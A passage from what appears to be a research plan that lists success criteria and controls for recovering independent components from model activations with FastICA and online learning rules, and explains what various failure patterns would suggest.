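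2. It matches at least 70% of the FastICA components that recur in five refits, with a correlation of at least 0.9 on new text. On the Gaussian control, fewer than 1% of its components exceed the median kurtosis of those on real activations.
3. At least half of its matched components have no counterpart in the randomly weighted model, judged by their correlation on the same text.
4. After 100 million more tokens with a different mix of languages and computer code, at least 95% of its labelled components still have a correlation of 0.95 with their earlier versions and pass their test sentences.

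The pattern of failures would be informative too. If Amari's rule succeeded and both local rules failed, locality would probably be the cause. If all the online rules failed from random weights but stayed close to the FastICA solution when started there, the problem would be finding the solution, and a batch fit could supply the starting point. If the rules recovered the planted sources but disagreed about the real components, the activations probably don't contain a unique set of independent sources. If a local rule met every condition but did no better than a weekly FastICA fit on public text, there would still be little reason to run it on a GPU.
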